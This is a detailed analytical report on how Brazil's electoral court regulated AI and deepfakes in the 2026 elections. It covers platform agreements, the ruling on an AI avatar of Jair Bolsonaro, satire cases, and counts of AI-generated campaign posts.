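X filed a plan even though the main penalty for not filing, a bar on selling election boosting, would have had little effect on it. According to its memorandum, the company does not allow political boosting in Brazil. A plan could still help X if the courts found paid election content on its service.

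The TSE ordinance rules out general commitments, so a company could not meet the requirement by resubmitting its memorandum to the court. X's 24-hour limit for processing reports is specific enough to measure, so it could go into a plan. Google's commitment to exchange information in good faith about deceptive AI would at least need details of what the company would share and when.

The plans also had to cover AI labels and the restricted period, but the six memoranda cover neither. A platform could therefore do everything in its memorandum and still have no working system for the court's main AI rules.

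### The AGU guide and the advisory council

On 3 August the TSE also released a guide intended to curb deepfakes and mislabelled AI content, in partnership with the Attorney General's Office (AGU), which represents the federal government in court. Such a guide can explain the existing rules to people who will never read a resolution, but it cannot add new ones. *AI Rules Set for Brazil’s 2026 Elections to Ban Deepfakes* (Silva, 2026) reported on the guide, though its headline could mislead readers because the deepfake ban dates from 2024.

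The choice of partner was slightly awkward because the AGU serves the federal government, whose head, Lula, was running for re-election. This matters little if a guide only restates the rules, but it would matter more if the guide took a position on a disputed point, such as whether an obvious caricature counts as a deepfake.

The next day Nunes Marques signed Ordinance 495, which set up an advisory council on information integrity and the 2026 elections. Formally, the TSE's *Portaria nº 495* (2026) amends an ordinance from 2017 instead of starting afresh. It gives the council ten seats:

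- technology and AI
- public security and organised crime
- media and the press
- public administration and budgets
- public health and voter protection
- constitutional or electoral law
- diplomacy and international relations
- academia or science
- civil society or the arts
- inclusion, sustainability or fundamental rights

The council has only one seat reserved for an expert in technology and AI, which is not many for a body that has to monitor the misuse of AI and the manipulation of digital content. Its members' range of expertise could help with other questions, such as whether an educational campaign will reach voters, but the council would probably need outside help to assess detection software or a chatbot's safeguards.

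The ordinance named no members. The court's president chooses them, and they are unpaid, though the court may cover their travel. They can carry out studies, recommend measures and suggest ways to cooperate with companies and universities. They also give opinions on matters the president refers to them. They cannot give orders to platforms, and the ordinance does not oblige the president to follow or publish their advice.

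The council was to meet monthly from August, with extra meetings if the president called them, which left time for only two or three ordinary meetings before the first round. Its mandate ends on 31 December unless the president extends it, so it could be more useful for reviewing the election than for influencing it.

### Cooperation without sanctions

Cláudio Albuquerque, who sits on the disinformation committee of Amazonas's regional electoral court, told Gusmão that the agreements speed up the handling of unlawful content. He denied that they amount to censorship or transfer decisions to the platforms. He is right that courts keep their power to order removals, but when the TSE uses one of these channels instead, the company decides, and X, Google and LinkedIn do so under their own rules.

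A post may disappear after the TSE reports it, even though no judge has ruled it unlawful, and the memoranda do not address this drawback for users. None of the six texts requires the company to tell the user where the report came from. X's memorandum does include a useful safeguard, which is that nobody should automatically treat action by X as confirmation that the user broke electoral law.

The more common objection is that companies can break their promises without consequence. X's memorandum rules out liability or sanctions if the company fails to meet its obligations, and Telegram's also rules out fines. The other four memoranda contain no penalties. But the waivers apply only to the promises in the memoranda and do not affect a platform's liability under Resolution 23.610.

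Experience from 2022 gives the objection some support. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil investigations show that big tech companies are breaking electoral court memorandum* describes a survey by NetLab, a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, for the newspaper O Globo. NetLab found that Meta approved at least 21 Facebook advertisements with electoral disinformation between 26 June and 31 July that year, despite its agreement with the TSE. A separate academic report found gaps in how Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube checked content.

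Paid advertisements are the easiest content for a platform to check before publication. If disinformation got through those checks, a promise of reasonable efforts on ordinary posts deserves some scepticism. The 21 advertisements do not show how often Meta's checks failed, because the figure leaves out the advertisements Meta rejected.

Rafael Hoff, a communications scholar at the Federal University of Amazonas, told Gusmão that penalties should be proportionate to the harm caused or the profit companies make from disinformation. That would give firms a stronger reason to act, but the TSE cannot create such penalties by itself. It could have insisted on firmer response times in the memoranda, though some companies might then have refused to sign. Even an unenforceable agreement is of some use to the court when it covers a tool like ElevenLabs', for which existing rules require little, but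 it is much less useful when a platform only promises to review posts that the law already obliges it to remove.

None of the six memoranda requires a company to publish how many reports the TSE sent, how quickly the company answered or how many posts it removed as a result. The court could have made the promises easier to check by requiring these figures. LinkedIn's half-yearly report will include data on its action against disinformation, but the memorandum does not require a separate count for the court's reports. Under Kwai's agreement, neither side may release information from their joint work unless both agree.

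## The AI-generated Jair Bolsonaro and the definition of a deepfake

On 25 July 2026, the Liberal Party (PL) held a convention in São Paulo to nominate Senator Flávio Bolsonaro for president. The party played a video in which an AI-generated Jair Bolsonaro endorsed his son. On 1 September, the TSE voted four to three not to punish Flávio. In the same judgment, it limited the deepfake ban to realistic content in electoral advertising.

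### The video and the complaint

Jair Bolsonaro could not have given the speech himself. He was serving his sentence for the attempted coup, under house arrest on humanitarian grounds. Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Federal Court justice overseeing the sentence, had barred him from using social media, even through other people. After Flávio published a letter from his father, Moraes extended the ban to political statements in any medium, according to *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (Souza, 2026). Jair had also lost his right to visits on 17 July, and Flávio could not see him for 90 days.

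The avatar opened with a disclaimer that the audience was watching "a simulation of my image and my voice" made with AI, as quoted in Correio Braziliense's *TSE contra a desinformação* (2026). It then complained of being "jailed and silenced by an arbitrary decision" and asked supporters to receive Flávio "with open arms" as their candidate, according to TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026). It also said that Brazil's future was "Flávio Bolsonaro president".

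Flávio's lawyers stressed that the picture also carried visible watermarks. The video therefore seems to have met most of the labelling rules in article 9-B. The dispute was about article 9-C, which bans deepfakes even if they are labelled.

Boa Informação's *PT pede investigação à PGR por uso de IA com Bolsonaro* (2026) reported the day after the convention that Lula's Workers' Party (PT) had asked the prosecutor-general to investigate. The party also complained to the TSE through the Brasil da Esperança federation, its alliance with the smaller parties PCdoB and PV. The federation argued that the video used AI unlawfully and was campaign advertising before the legal date of 16 August. It wanted the court to penalise Flávio and order the video's removal. Brasil de Fato's *Federação do PT recorre ao TSE para retirar postagens de deep fake* (2026) reported that the federation filed a complaint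 about deepfake posts on 30 July.

In their reply to the court, Flávio's lawyers called the avatar a "technological puppet" and compared it to the paper dolls and masks that Brazilian campaigns have long used. The comparison is weak, because a mask does not speak in the voice of the person it depicts. The lawyers won the case on their other argument, that the video was not early advertising because it never asked for votes and the party had shown it at its own convention.

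### A divided court in August

Nunes Marques was the rapporteur, the judge who prepares a case and votes first. Before the hearing, he told the press that the use of AI could not be treated as a crime and that the technology was part of everyday life. Souza took this as a sign of how the case would go. The remark was general but unwise from a judge about to decide a case on the subject.

His colleagues were less sure. Imirante's *TSE se reúne nesta quinta em busca de consenso sobre IA* (2026) reported on 11 August that the judges would meet that Thursday to seek a common position. Fuzeira's *O que esperar do veredicto do TSE sobre o uso de deepfakes* (2026) reported that by the 14th they still disagreed about how far the ban reached and were unsure which penalties to apply. Brasil de Fato's *TSE discute limites para uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições* (2026) reported a meeting on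 18 August, two days after the campaign opened. The judges met behind closed doors and made no statement.

On 25 August André Mendonça, the court's vice-president, ordered the removal of a video containing scenes that Flávio's campaign said were AI fakes of him, and used the order to suggest his own definition of a deepfake for the whole court. Under this definition, which Gazeta de Novo's *Mendonça propõe tese para julgamento sobre deep fake no TSE* (2026) prints in full, synthetic audio or video is a deepfake only if it is realistic or plausible enough to create a "false perception of authenticity". The test is objective, so nobody has to prove that a particular voter was deceived. Mendonça wanted to separate deepfakes from other synthetic content so that rulings would be more predictable.

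The journalist Borges (2026), in *André Mendonça propõe amenizar entendimento de deepfake*, described the proposal as a loosening of the rule. It was looser than the TSE's Fortaleza ruling of 8 May, which required no proof that a fake could mislead anyone. That ruling was unanimous, and Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva wrote the leading opinion.

The court scheduled the convention case for 1 September, as Brasil de Fato's *TSE marca julgamento sobre vídeo de Bolsonaro feito por IA* (2026) reported. Besides deciding the fine, the ruling could affect more than 50 other cases, including some about videos that simulated political endorsements, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026).

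### The votes of 1 September

Nunes Marques voted against a penalty, and Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira joined him. He considered the convention a closed event even though the party had broadcast it on YouTube, and said that a message of support to party members "is not necessarily to be confused with advertising directed at the electorate". He also said that using AI at a convention did not in itself show an intention to get round electoral law (Abrão, 2026, *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro*).

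Cueva opened the dissent, and Floriano de Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha voted with him. According to TVT News, they argued that the court should have taken account of the AI manipulation whether or not the avatar explicitly asked for votes.

Appointments alone do not explain the result. Jair Bolsonaro's two appointees, Nunes Marques and Mendonça, voted in his son's favour, and the two lawyers on the bench, whose seats the President of the Republic fills, voted against. But the majority also needed the votes of Ferreira, who comes from the Superior Court of Justice, and Toffoli, whom Lula had appointed to the Supreme Federal Court.

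In a separate vote, the court decided five to two that the deepfake ban applies only to electoral advertising. Cueva and Azevedo Marques dissented, according to Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026). So Aranha accepted the limit but still voted against Flávio, presumably because she thought the video was advertising.

AP (2026) instead reports that the court defined a deepfake in the five-to-two vote. The accounts are compatible if the judges voted on the definition and its limit together, and TVT News presents the two as parts of one decision. All three accounts define a deepfake in essentially the same way, as synthetic content, made or altered with AI or equivalent technology, that realistically creates, reproduces or alters a person's image, voice or statements.

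Under that definition, the avatar was very probably a deepfake, since the party had made it to imitate a living man's face and voice. But the majority did not need to decide whether it was one, because a deepfake outside electoral advertising no longer breaks the ban. The ruling is therefore a poor guide to how realistic a video may be, since Flávio's win did not depend on the avatar's realism.

The reports also differ on how final the decision was. Meio News says the court rejected an urgent request, which would formally leave the complaint open, while TVT News and AP say it decided not to punish the candidate. In practice the difference is small, because four of the seven judges had already rejected the claim that the video was advertising.

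### A party event on YouTube

The majority's approach has a sensible purpose. Parties have to choose their candidates before the campaign begins, and they naturally praise them when they do. The Elections Law lets politicians promote a future candidacy at this stage as long as nobody explicitly asks for votes. If streaming an event turned every speech at it into advertising, a party would have to keep cameras out to hold a normal convention.

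However, "closed event" is an odd description of a national convention streamed on YouTube, because a party does not need a public broadcast to reach its own delegates. Moraes had described the video as widely circulated on social media, and the endorsement was more useful to Flávio with undecided voters than with delegates who had come to nominate him.

The text of Resolution 23.610 also supports the dissenters more than the result suggests. Since 2024, the resolution has applied the deepfake ban to political and electoral content outside the campaign period, and it is hard to describe an endorsement of a presidential candidate as anything other than political or electoral content. The majority could answer that article 9-C itself refers to electoral advertising, but if the ban covers only advertising, extending it to other political content has very little effect.

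Under Article 3-A of the resolution, a message is early advertising if it explicitly asks for votes or if it spreads electoral content by a method forbidden during the campaign, such as a deepfake. On this reading, the federation did not have to find a request for votes in the avatar's speech, because the use of a deepfake was enough to make the video early advertising. The majority instead asked whether the video was advertising before considering how the party made it.

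The TSE's March resolution requires internal party advertising on the internet to follow the Elections Law's articles on online campaigning "where applicable". That phrase leaves judges plenty of discretion, and the paragraph containing it does not mention AI. Still, it shows that in March the judges considered internal party messages subject to at least some online rules.

By four votes to three, the court held that an online broadcast does not automatically turn a message of support into early advertising. This does not give conventions complete immunity, because judges must still look at the content, language, intended audience and context.

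This matters most for clips. If Flávio's campaign had cut twenty seconds from the video and paid to boost them on Instagram on 5 September, the ban would have applied, because a clip shown to voters during the official campaign would have been advertising. A supporter who reposted the same clip without payment would be a harder case. The judge would have to decide whether the post was still a record of a party event or had become an advertisement for the candidate.

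Parties had to hold their 2026 conventions by 5 August, almost four weeks before the ruling, so by then no party could copy the PL's idea at another nominating convention that year. The lesson will be more useful in 2028, when parties nominate candidates for mayor across the country and any of them can stream an avatar of a popular but absent politician.

### The definition and the written ban

On 1 September, the judges interpreted the resolution without amending it. The table compares the wording of the resolution's article 9-C with Mendonça's proposal and the definition the court adopted.

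| Element | Article 9-C | Mendonça, 25 August | TSE, 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Audio, video or both | Audio, video or both | Synthetic content |
| Realism | Not mentioned | Able to create a false impression of authenticity | Enough to simulate a real recording |
| Person shown | Living, dead or fictitious | Not specified | Living, dead or fictitious |
| Setting | Used to help or harm a candidacy | Not specified | Electoral advertising |
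| Permission | Makes no difference | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

"Synthetic content" is potentially broader than the written ban, which refers only to audio and video, because the term also covers AI-generated photographs and text. A fake photograph of a candidate taking a bribe is realistic, uses a real person's image and can do as much harm as a video. But the court may not create penalties, so it should hesitate to extend one by interpretation.

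An impersonator who imitates Lula's voice without software does not produce synthetic content, however good the imitation. Neither does a campaign that uses an unaltered clip of an old speech, even if the clip leaves out something important. The campaign may, however, break the rule on facts taken out of context.

The court added realism to its definition of a deepfake and so gave up the literal reading of the ban less than four months after the Fortaleza ruling.

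The required degree of realism is less clear. TVT News writes of a "high" degree, while Meio News reports that the content must be realistic enough to simulate a real recording. Neither account gives a method for measuring this. A clip that looks artificial on a judge's large monitor may look genuine on a cheap phone after WhatsApp has compressed it. The phone is the better standard because most voters would see the clip on one.

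Coura (2026), in *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake*, reports that the majority required both realism and verisimilitude, meaning that the scene must be believable as well as well made. Under that test, a flawless AI video of Lula riding a jaguar through Congress would be lawful as labelled satire, because the man and the animal look real but no sensible viewer would believe that it happened. Mendonça's version joined the two words with "or", so technical realism alone would make the same video a deepfake.

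Mendonça's wording also creates a problem with labels, because a campaign could argue that a video that begins by announcing it is fake gives nobody a false impression of authenticity. The adopted definition, as reported, depends on the recording itself, so a notice would make no difference. That fits article 9-C better, because its ban also covers labelled content. It is also more practical, since anyone who reposts a clip can cut off the opening notice.

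The reference to living, dead or fictitious people comes directly from the 2024 text. It is slightly hard to reconcile with the realism test, because no authentic recording of a fictitious person can exist. The most natural solution is to ask whether viewers would think the figure was a real person on camera.

### Four examples

A candidate for deputy with little money for filming might pay for an avatar that looks and sounds like her and have it read her programme. Even if she approves every word and labels the video, an avatar that could pass for real footage meets the definition of a deepfake, and article 9-C bans it despite her permission. José Jance Marques, a lawyer and AI researcher whom Souza interviewed in July, took the opposite view, that nothing prevents people from generating avatars of themselves. That is hard to accept for campaign advertising, because the resolution's ban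 applies "even with authorisation". After 1 September, she could use an avatar that is obviously drawn instead.

If a campaign publishes an AI cartoon of an opposing governor as a pirate burying public money, the cartoon could be a deepfake on the literal reading, because AI altered the governor's image. Under the new definition it is not a deepfake, and the campaign only has to label it, provided the cartoon makes no false factual claim.

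Even if the picture is harmless, the video could count as a deepfake if the pirate speaks with a precise clone of the governor's voice, because the voice is realistic and the definition covers voices as well as images. Somebody could extract the audio and circulate it as a leaked recording. To avoid this, a careful campaign would hire a comedian to imitate the governor's voice.

A candidate in Rio de Janeiro might use AI to imitate the voice of Leonel Brizola, a former governor who died in 2004, endorsing him in the 2026 election. Most people know that Brizola is dead, so they are unlikely to think the endorsement is authentic, and the candidate would have had a reasonable defence under Mendonça's wording. The adopted definition expressly includes dead people, so the ban applies if the voice sounds like a real recording.

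This is stricter than necessary to prevent deception, though it also protects people who can no longer object. The candidate could still play a genuine speech by Brizola and tell voters why it inspired him.

A campaign for governor might generate a video of a woman in her fifties who stands in a clinic and says that she no longer waits months for an appointment. The video copies nobody's likeness, and viewers may not care who she is. But they will probably take her for a real patient, and her testimony has value as evidence only if she is one. The video would break the ban because it is an advertisement that uses a realistic fictitious person to favour a candidacy.

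A paid actress speaking the same lines would not count as synthetic content, though voters who watched her would be no better informed. The definition treats the two differently because it depends on the technology used. One reason to accept this distinction is that a campaign can generate a different grateful patient for every town in the state in an afternoon.

### Permission from a man under house arrest

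While the TSE considered the case as a question of advertising, Moraes considered whether the video breached Jair Bolsonaro's sentence. He gave the former president's lawyers 48 hours to say whether their client had authorised it. Souza and a colleague, Iago Mac Cord, reported in the same newspaper that either answer could have caused trouble. If Jair had agreed, he had disobeyed the order against political statements and could have been moved from house arrest to prison. If he had not, Moraes wrote, Flávio and the party had disobeyed the order and might also have made a deepfake.

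The lawyers replied that Jair had given no permission and, because of his isolation, could not have given any. They added that his children had used his public image in politics for years without his objecting, and attributed this to the natural trust between a father and his sons. The lawyers thus protected Jair without quite accusing Flávio of doing something his father opposed.

Marques doubted that the party could have made such an avatar without Jair's help. He told Souza that the leading commercial services require a person to read out phrases and codes live before cloning them. He also thought that these services kept records which the TSE could request. This is a useful line of inquiry, but it does not disprove the lawyers' account, because open software has no such check and there are many hours of video of Jair Bolsonaro.

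Whether Bolsonaro gave permission should not have mattered to the TSE. Moraes treated the lack of permission as part of what makes a deepfake, but article 9-C bans deepfakes whether or not the person consented. If consent were a defence, Bolsonaro could have made the video more acceptable under electoral law by breaking the terms of his sentence to give it, which would be absurd.

Jair's support for Flávio was no secret, so the avatar video probably misled few people about what he thought. A better objection than lack of consent is that the video supplied a performance the Supreme Federal Court had forbidden him to give. If a party can replace a barred speaker with a copy, an order silencing him loses much of its effect. The TSE majority left this problem to Moraes. Whether such an order is fair is a separate question for the court that made it.

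### A standard set during the campaign

The ruling came 16 days after the campaign opened and 33 days before the first round. Parties had known the wording of the ban since 2024, but for those 16 days nobody could be sure whether it covered an obvious caricature. The strict Fortaleza ruling suggested that it did, and Mendonça's order of 25 August that it did not.

The court could have avoided much of this if it had accepted, rather than rejected, the suggestion in March to limit the ban to believable imitations. Campaigns would then have had more than five months to prepare. Once the convention case arrived in late July, the judges could hardly ignore it, and deciding late was better than leaving dozens of complaints to different judges with different definitions.

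Changing the standard in the middle of an election also carries legal risk. In 2012 the Supreme Federal Court held that when the TSE changes its case law during an election, the new interpretation should apply only from the next one. A candidate might object if the looser realism test lets an opponent escape punishment for an unconvincing clone. The majority would probably answer that the Fortaleza case concerned the 2024 election, so the court had not yet settled the rule for 2026.

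The definition had to cover a large amount of campaign material. AP reports that broadcasters had to carry 14 minutes of 30-second campaign advertisements a day, nearly 1,000 of them in all, as well as blocks of twelve and a half minutes for the presidential candidates. There was also online material. Not all the pending cases depended on the new wording. Some of those that Jornal de Brasília mentioned involved invented opinion polls. A chart of false figures is not in itself a deepfake, though a video of a fabricated newsreader presenting it would be.

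Neither camp had opposed the deepfake ban, but each wanted it read more broadly for the other side's material than for its own. The PT's federation treated a labelled avatar at a convention as a serious breach, while Flávio's lawyers called it a puppet. A month later his campaign persuaded Mendonça to order the removal of AI scenes of Flávio himself, and his party had already gone to court over a post about him by Lindbergh Farias, a PT deputy, as the TSE (2026) recorded in its decision of 14 August.

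## Two rulings on criticism, satire and altered voices

In two 2026 decisions, the TSE had to distinguish unlawful AI content from ordinary political attacks and humour. In May it upheld a fine against Evandro Leitão, a 2024 candidate for mayor of Fortaleza, for fake celebrity endorsements that a lower court had considered harmless. In August it ordered PT deputy Lindbergh Farias to take down an unlabelled video mocking Flávio Bolsonaro, but left him free to repeat the criticism.

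### A football match on Instagram

On 13 June, in the first days of the World Cup, Farias posted a video of an invented football match in which Lula's team beat its political opponents. It used realistic figures resembling Lula, Farias and Flávio. Farias wrote in the caption that on public security Lula was thrashing the "famílicia quadrilheira". "Famílicia" combines the Portuguese words for "family" and "militia", the name for the armed groups that control parts of Rio de Janeiro, and "quadrilheira" means roughly "gangster". He added that Flávio's side wanted organised crime to take over the state.

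Flávio's party, the PL, complained that this was negative campaigning before the legal date. It argued that the video showed Flávio in a demeaning fictitious situation, carried no AI label and came close to being a deepfake. According to the TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), the PL counted 30,600 views on a profile with about 727,000 followers.

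André Mendonça, the judge in charge, could grant an interim order only if the complaint looked likely to succeed and delay could cause damage. He started from the principle that electoral courts should interfere as little as possible in public debate, and wrote that satire and football metaphors do not in themselves justify removal. But Farias had used realistic images of real people without a visible notice. The figures did not look like crude caricatures, and people often watch short clips quickly and without context, so some viewers could be confused despite the playful tone.

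Mendonça's case for urgency was weaker. He described the post's reach as high, but 30,600 views is tiny in an electorate of more than 150 million, and the post was two months old when the full bench unanimously confirmed his order on 14 August. The missing label was a stronger basis for the order, because the duty to label applies regardless of how many people watch.

### Why the order covered only one post

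Mendonça gave Farias and Instagram 24 hours to remove the post. He also barred Farias from reposting or boosting the video, or anything substantially equivalent, on any network without a clear AI label. Farias faced a daily fine if he disobeyed.

The PL had asked the court to go further by having platforms block copies automatically and by warning other platforms in advance. The blocking would rely on a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file and compares with the codes of new uploads. A simple hash misses a copy if someone trims a second from it. Software that tolerates such edits catches more copies but may also catch a news report that shows the clip.

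Mendonça refused both requests for now because broadly blocking future posts could affect legitimate criticism, journalism and discussion of the case itself. The PL could ask again if it found specific copies, coordinated sharing or an attempt to get round the order.

The court had shown the same reluctance in February, when it declined to stop a samba school's Carnival tribute to Lula. According to the TSE's *Informativo de Jurisprudência* (2026), an official digest of its rulings, Estela Aranha held that judges could punish unlawful campaigning afterwards but could not censor a performance in advance.

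This approach protects speech, but the victim of a fake has to search for the copies, and some will be out of reach. In June, for example, the court upheld the acquittal of two voters from Várzea Grande, in Mato Grosso, because a message in a private group, even a large one, is not in itself negative campaign advertising.

### Opinions and checkable acts

When the football case reached the full bench, Mendonça added a passage on how to tell criticism from a false accusation. The harshness of the language is not decisive. Calling a candidate close to organised crime, or tolerant of it, may be an opinion about the candidate's alliances, votes or failures to act. But claiming that the candidate took money from a gang, met its members or embezzled funds is an assertion of fact, and it needs at least a minimal factual basis.

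The distinction did not decide the case, since Mendonça had already ordered the removal because of the missing label. It is also hard to apply, because a judge has to interpret the whole post before knowing which category a word belongs to. "Quadrilheira" suggests membership of a criminal gang, which is on Mendonça's list of checkable accusations, yet he accepted that phrases like those in the caption could be exaggerated criticism in some contexts. That is a sensible reading of a caption about a football match.

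Images make this harder still, because a realistic video always shows someone doing something specific. Nobody would investigate whether Flávio had lost a football match to Lula, since the match only stands for an argument about policy. But viewers may take a fake scene of a private meeting as evidence that the meeting took place. In August Mendonça also ordered the removal of an AI video of Flávio with the banker Daniel Vorcaro, according to a short entry in the OECD's *Brazilian Electoral Court Orders Removal of AI-Generated Deepfake Targeting Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026). He ordered this even though the account that posted the video identified itself as satire in its name, "Brasil Sátira do Poder".

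Flávio's own campaign material could also break the rules. Tarde's *TSE manda apagar vídeo de Flávio Bolsonaro que associa Lulinha a desvios* (2026) reported in September that the court had ordered him to delete a deepfake linking Lula's son to the diversion of social security money. Embezzlement is one of Mendonça's examples of a checkable act.

Predictions fit neither category well. On 8 October, Mendonça ordered Farias and another deputy, André Janones, to remove a video about measures Flávio would supposedly take as president, as Gazeta de Novo's *Mendonça determina remoção de vídeo de deputados contrários a Flávio* (2026) reported. A judge can check whether a candidate has proposed a measure, but nobody can check in advance what he will do as president.

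### Fake endorsements in Fortaleza

Leitão, who won the 2024 race for the PT, had posted a video on his own TikTok profile in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo seemed to say "Closed with Leitão", a literal translation of a slogan that means roughly "I'm with Leitão". AI had altered their speech. The judgment does not identify who made the video, but Leitão was responsible for publishing it. His rival from the PL, André Fernandes, opposed him in the case.

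The complaint alleged undisclosed use of AI, a deepfake, advertising in a foreign language and an attempt to create "mental states" in voters. The last two allegations are based on Brazil's Electoral Code of 1965, which requires campaign advertising to be in Portuguese and forbids artificial manipulation of the public's emotions.

An electoral judge fined Leitão R$15,000. Ceará's regional court cancelled the fine because it did not believe the video could help or harm a candidacy. At the TSE, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, ruling alone, restored the fine, and Leitão appealed to the full bench.

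Leitão argued that the ban was aimed at subtle manipulation, whereas his video was an obvious joke with crude editing. He cited a Supreme Federal Court ruling that freedom of expression covers satire and exaggeration, and regional court decisions that required a deepfake to look believable. The deepfake ban is a paragraph of article 9-C, whose opening sentence prohibits only false or distorted facts that could harm the election. Leitão also argued that the paragraph could apply only to content that met this condition.

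The TSE unanimously rejected his appeal in an online session that ended on 8 May. Cueva held that falsifying digital content for electoral purposes was enough, without proof that it could mislead anyone. On this reading, the deepfake paragraph applies on its own, and the regional court was wrong to look for an effect on the race. The paragraph does not mention deception, which supports his reading. But Cueva did not answer the argument about satire, which was the strongest part of Leitão's defence.

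The bench also refused to reduce the fine, which was within the legal limits. Cueva followed earlier TSE rulings that apply article 57-D to people who post under their own names.

He cited as precedent a 2025 decision in which Mendonça upheld a fine for a fake endorsement by Donald Trump. Mendonça also voted against Leitão in May, but three months later he proposed the realism test that would have given Leitão a defence.

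Other judges soon used the Fortaleza ruling. Alexandre de Moraes quoted its main passage in his July order about the AI-generated Jair Bolsonaro, according to Correio Braziliense (2026). The TSE's own language was less consistent. On 11 June, in a case about an alleged plan to make fake videos of an opponent committing crimes, it called the deepfake ban absolute but described the banned content as having an "appearance of verisimilitude". Nobody had made the videos, so the court found no abuse and did not have to decide whether the ban was absolute or limited to content that looks real.

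### How the cases differ

| | Farias's football match | Leitão's endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To attack an opponent | To invent support for himself |
| Realism | Enough to confuse some viewers | Irrelevant to the TSE's decision |
| Label | Its absence was the main reason for removal | Allegedly missing, but not the reason for the fine |
| Harm | Risk of confusion and rapid spread | No proof required |
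| Remedy | Removal and a ban on unlabelled reposting | Fine of R$15,000 |
| Stage | Interim order | Penalty upheld on appeal |

The hostile video had the milder consequence, partly because the case was at an earlier stage and the court could still fine Farias when it decided the complaint. The judges also relied on different articles. Mendonça relied mainly on article 9-B, under which a label can make AI content lawful, while Cueva relied on article 9-C, which bans deepfakes even if they are labelled.

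It is hard to say why the two videos belonged under different articles, since both showed real people doing things they had never done. In *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, Coura, Liz and Gomes criticise the rules for treating similar situations inconsistently. They consider the division between deepfakes and other AI content inadequate because deepfakes used to start from an existing video, whereas generative AI can now produce the same result without one.

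In a separate vote on the football video, Floriano de Azevedo Marques avoided the problem by finding that the video broke both articles. He considered invented speech false in itself, even if it flatters the person shown, because voters should base their decisions on real material. Under his approach, a label would not have made the video legal. He still supported Mendonça's order, which barred only unlabelled reposting.

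### Both videos under the September definition

The definition of a deepfake that the court adopted on 1 September covers only electoral advertising realistic enough to simulate a real recording. Leitão would probably have avoided the fine under this definition. His video was campaign advertising, but a judge would have had to examine how convincing it looked and sounded, which the TSE had considered unnecessary in May. If the editing was as crude as he claimed, the video would not have counted as a deepfake. He would still have had to label it, and a judge could have ordered its removal if he had not, though it is doubtful that a missing label alone would justify a fine.

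The removal of Farias's video would still be valid under the new definition, because the duty to label covers AI content whether or not it is a deepfake. Mendonça justified the removal by finding that the figures looked real enough to confuse people, which also brings the video close to the September definition of a deepfake. A deepfake in electoral advertising is unlawful even with a label, so Farias could have followed Mendonça's order exactly, reposted the video with a prominent notice and still faced a second complaint.

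His best defence would be that the match was implausible, because few voters would believe that the president had played against Flávio Bolsonaro, however natural the players looked. The defence would fail if the court required only realistic images, but the journalist Kalleo Coura reported that the test also includes verisimilitude.

### The case for protecting jokes

The free-speech objection is strongest against the Fortaleza ruling. Few people in Fortaleza were likely to believe that Taylor Swift supported a candidate for mayor, and the regional court had found that the video could not affect the race. The fine therefore punished the use of a technique without any finding that it had done harm. The judgment does not explain how to make an AI parody safely, so a candidate with little money might give up on humour altogether.

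Azevedo Marques replies that any invented speech damages a debate that ought to rest on facts. That argument would also apply to cartoonists and comedians, who have always invented words for politicians. A better defence of the strict rule is that judges will disagree about which fakes are convincing, whereas campaigns at least know in advance what to avoid if the ban has no realism test.

The September definition gave up some of that certainty to make room for obvious parody, which was reasonable. It leaves fewer grounds for objection in cases like Farias's. He could make the same accusations in writing, in a cartoon or with actors, and labelling a harmless AI parody is a very small burden on its author. A notice may spoil jokes that work only if viewers are briefly fooled, but such jokes are also the most likely to mislead someone who sees only the clip.

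## AI content and enforcement in the October 2026 elections

Lula won re-election on 25 October 2026, beating Flávio Bolsonaro in the run-off. The day before, The Rio Times reported that the fact-checking agency Lupa had counted 1,423 election posts made with AI since the campaign opened on 16 August, 54% of them without a label. Earlier figures from the same project suggest that official campaign accounts labelled about two-thirds of their AI posts, and other users about one-third. The TSE faced a record number of cases. Its president, Kassio Nunes Marques, judged the platforms' preparations a success on the night of the first round, before any company had reported its results.

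### How Lupa counted AI posts

The most detailed figures cover the campaign up to 28 September and come from VigIA, a Lupa project that works with Recod.ai, an AI laboratory at the University of Campinas. According to *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições* (Bezerra, 2026), the researchers collected 1,941 suspicious-looking political posts and had analysed 972 of them by early October. They ran each of the 972 through three detection tools, reviewed the results themselves, and confirmed the use of AI in 920.

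That is 95% of the posts they analysed, but it does not measure AI's share of all political content, because the researchers started with posts that already looked suspicious. Fakes that raised no suspicion never entered the sample, so the count probably misses some of the most deceptive material. Human review helps with the opposite error, when software flags a genuine recording as synthetic.

The total also depends on how fast the researchers analyzed posts. Nearly a thousand were still unanalyzed when VigIA published its September figures, so part of the later rise to 1,423 may come from this backlog rather than from new posts.

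VigIA classified 554 of the 920 posts, or 60%, as deepfakes. DFRLab had counted 78 in the 2024 municipal elections, over a period four times as long. Better and cheaper tools probably explain some of the increase, but the two counts are not comparable. DFRLab relied mainly on keyword searches, while VigIA examined the content itself and also counted fakes of celebrities. VigIA's count also comes from a presidential election year.

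The 554 deepfakes may include lawful content, because VigIA's definition is broader than the one the court adopted in September. VigIA counts any video or image that makes a real person appear to say or do something that never happened. Researchers could therefore count an AI picture of Lula as a medieval king as a deepfake, even though it could be a lawful joke if labelled.

### Campaign accounts and everyone else

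Candidates and parties published 29 of the deepfakes, and ordinary users, including anonymous accounts, published the other 525. Bezerra also reports that official campaign accounts published 24.5% of all the AI posts, or about 225.

| Who posted | AI posts | Without a label | Deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official campaign accounts | About 225 | 75 (33%) | 29 (13%) |
| All other accounts | About 695 | 474 (68%) | 525 (76%) |

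The difference is consistent with the rules deterring campaigns. Candidates are identifiable, can lose their registration, and have opponents whose lawyers monitor their posts. Anonymous users have no registration to lose, and a fine has little force against someone the court cannot identify. Beatriz Farrugia, who led the study, considers this a serious problem for enforcement.

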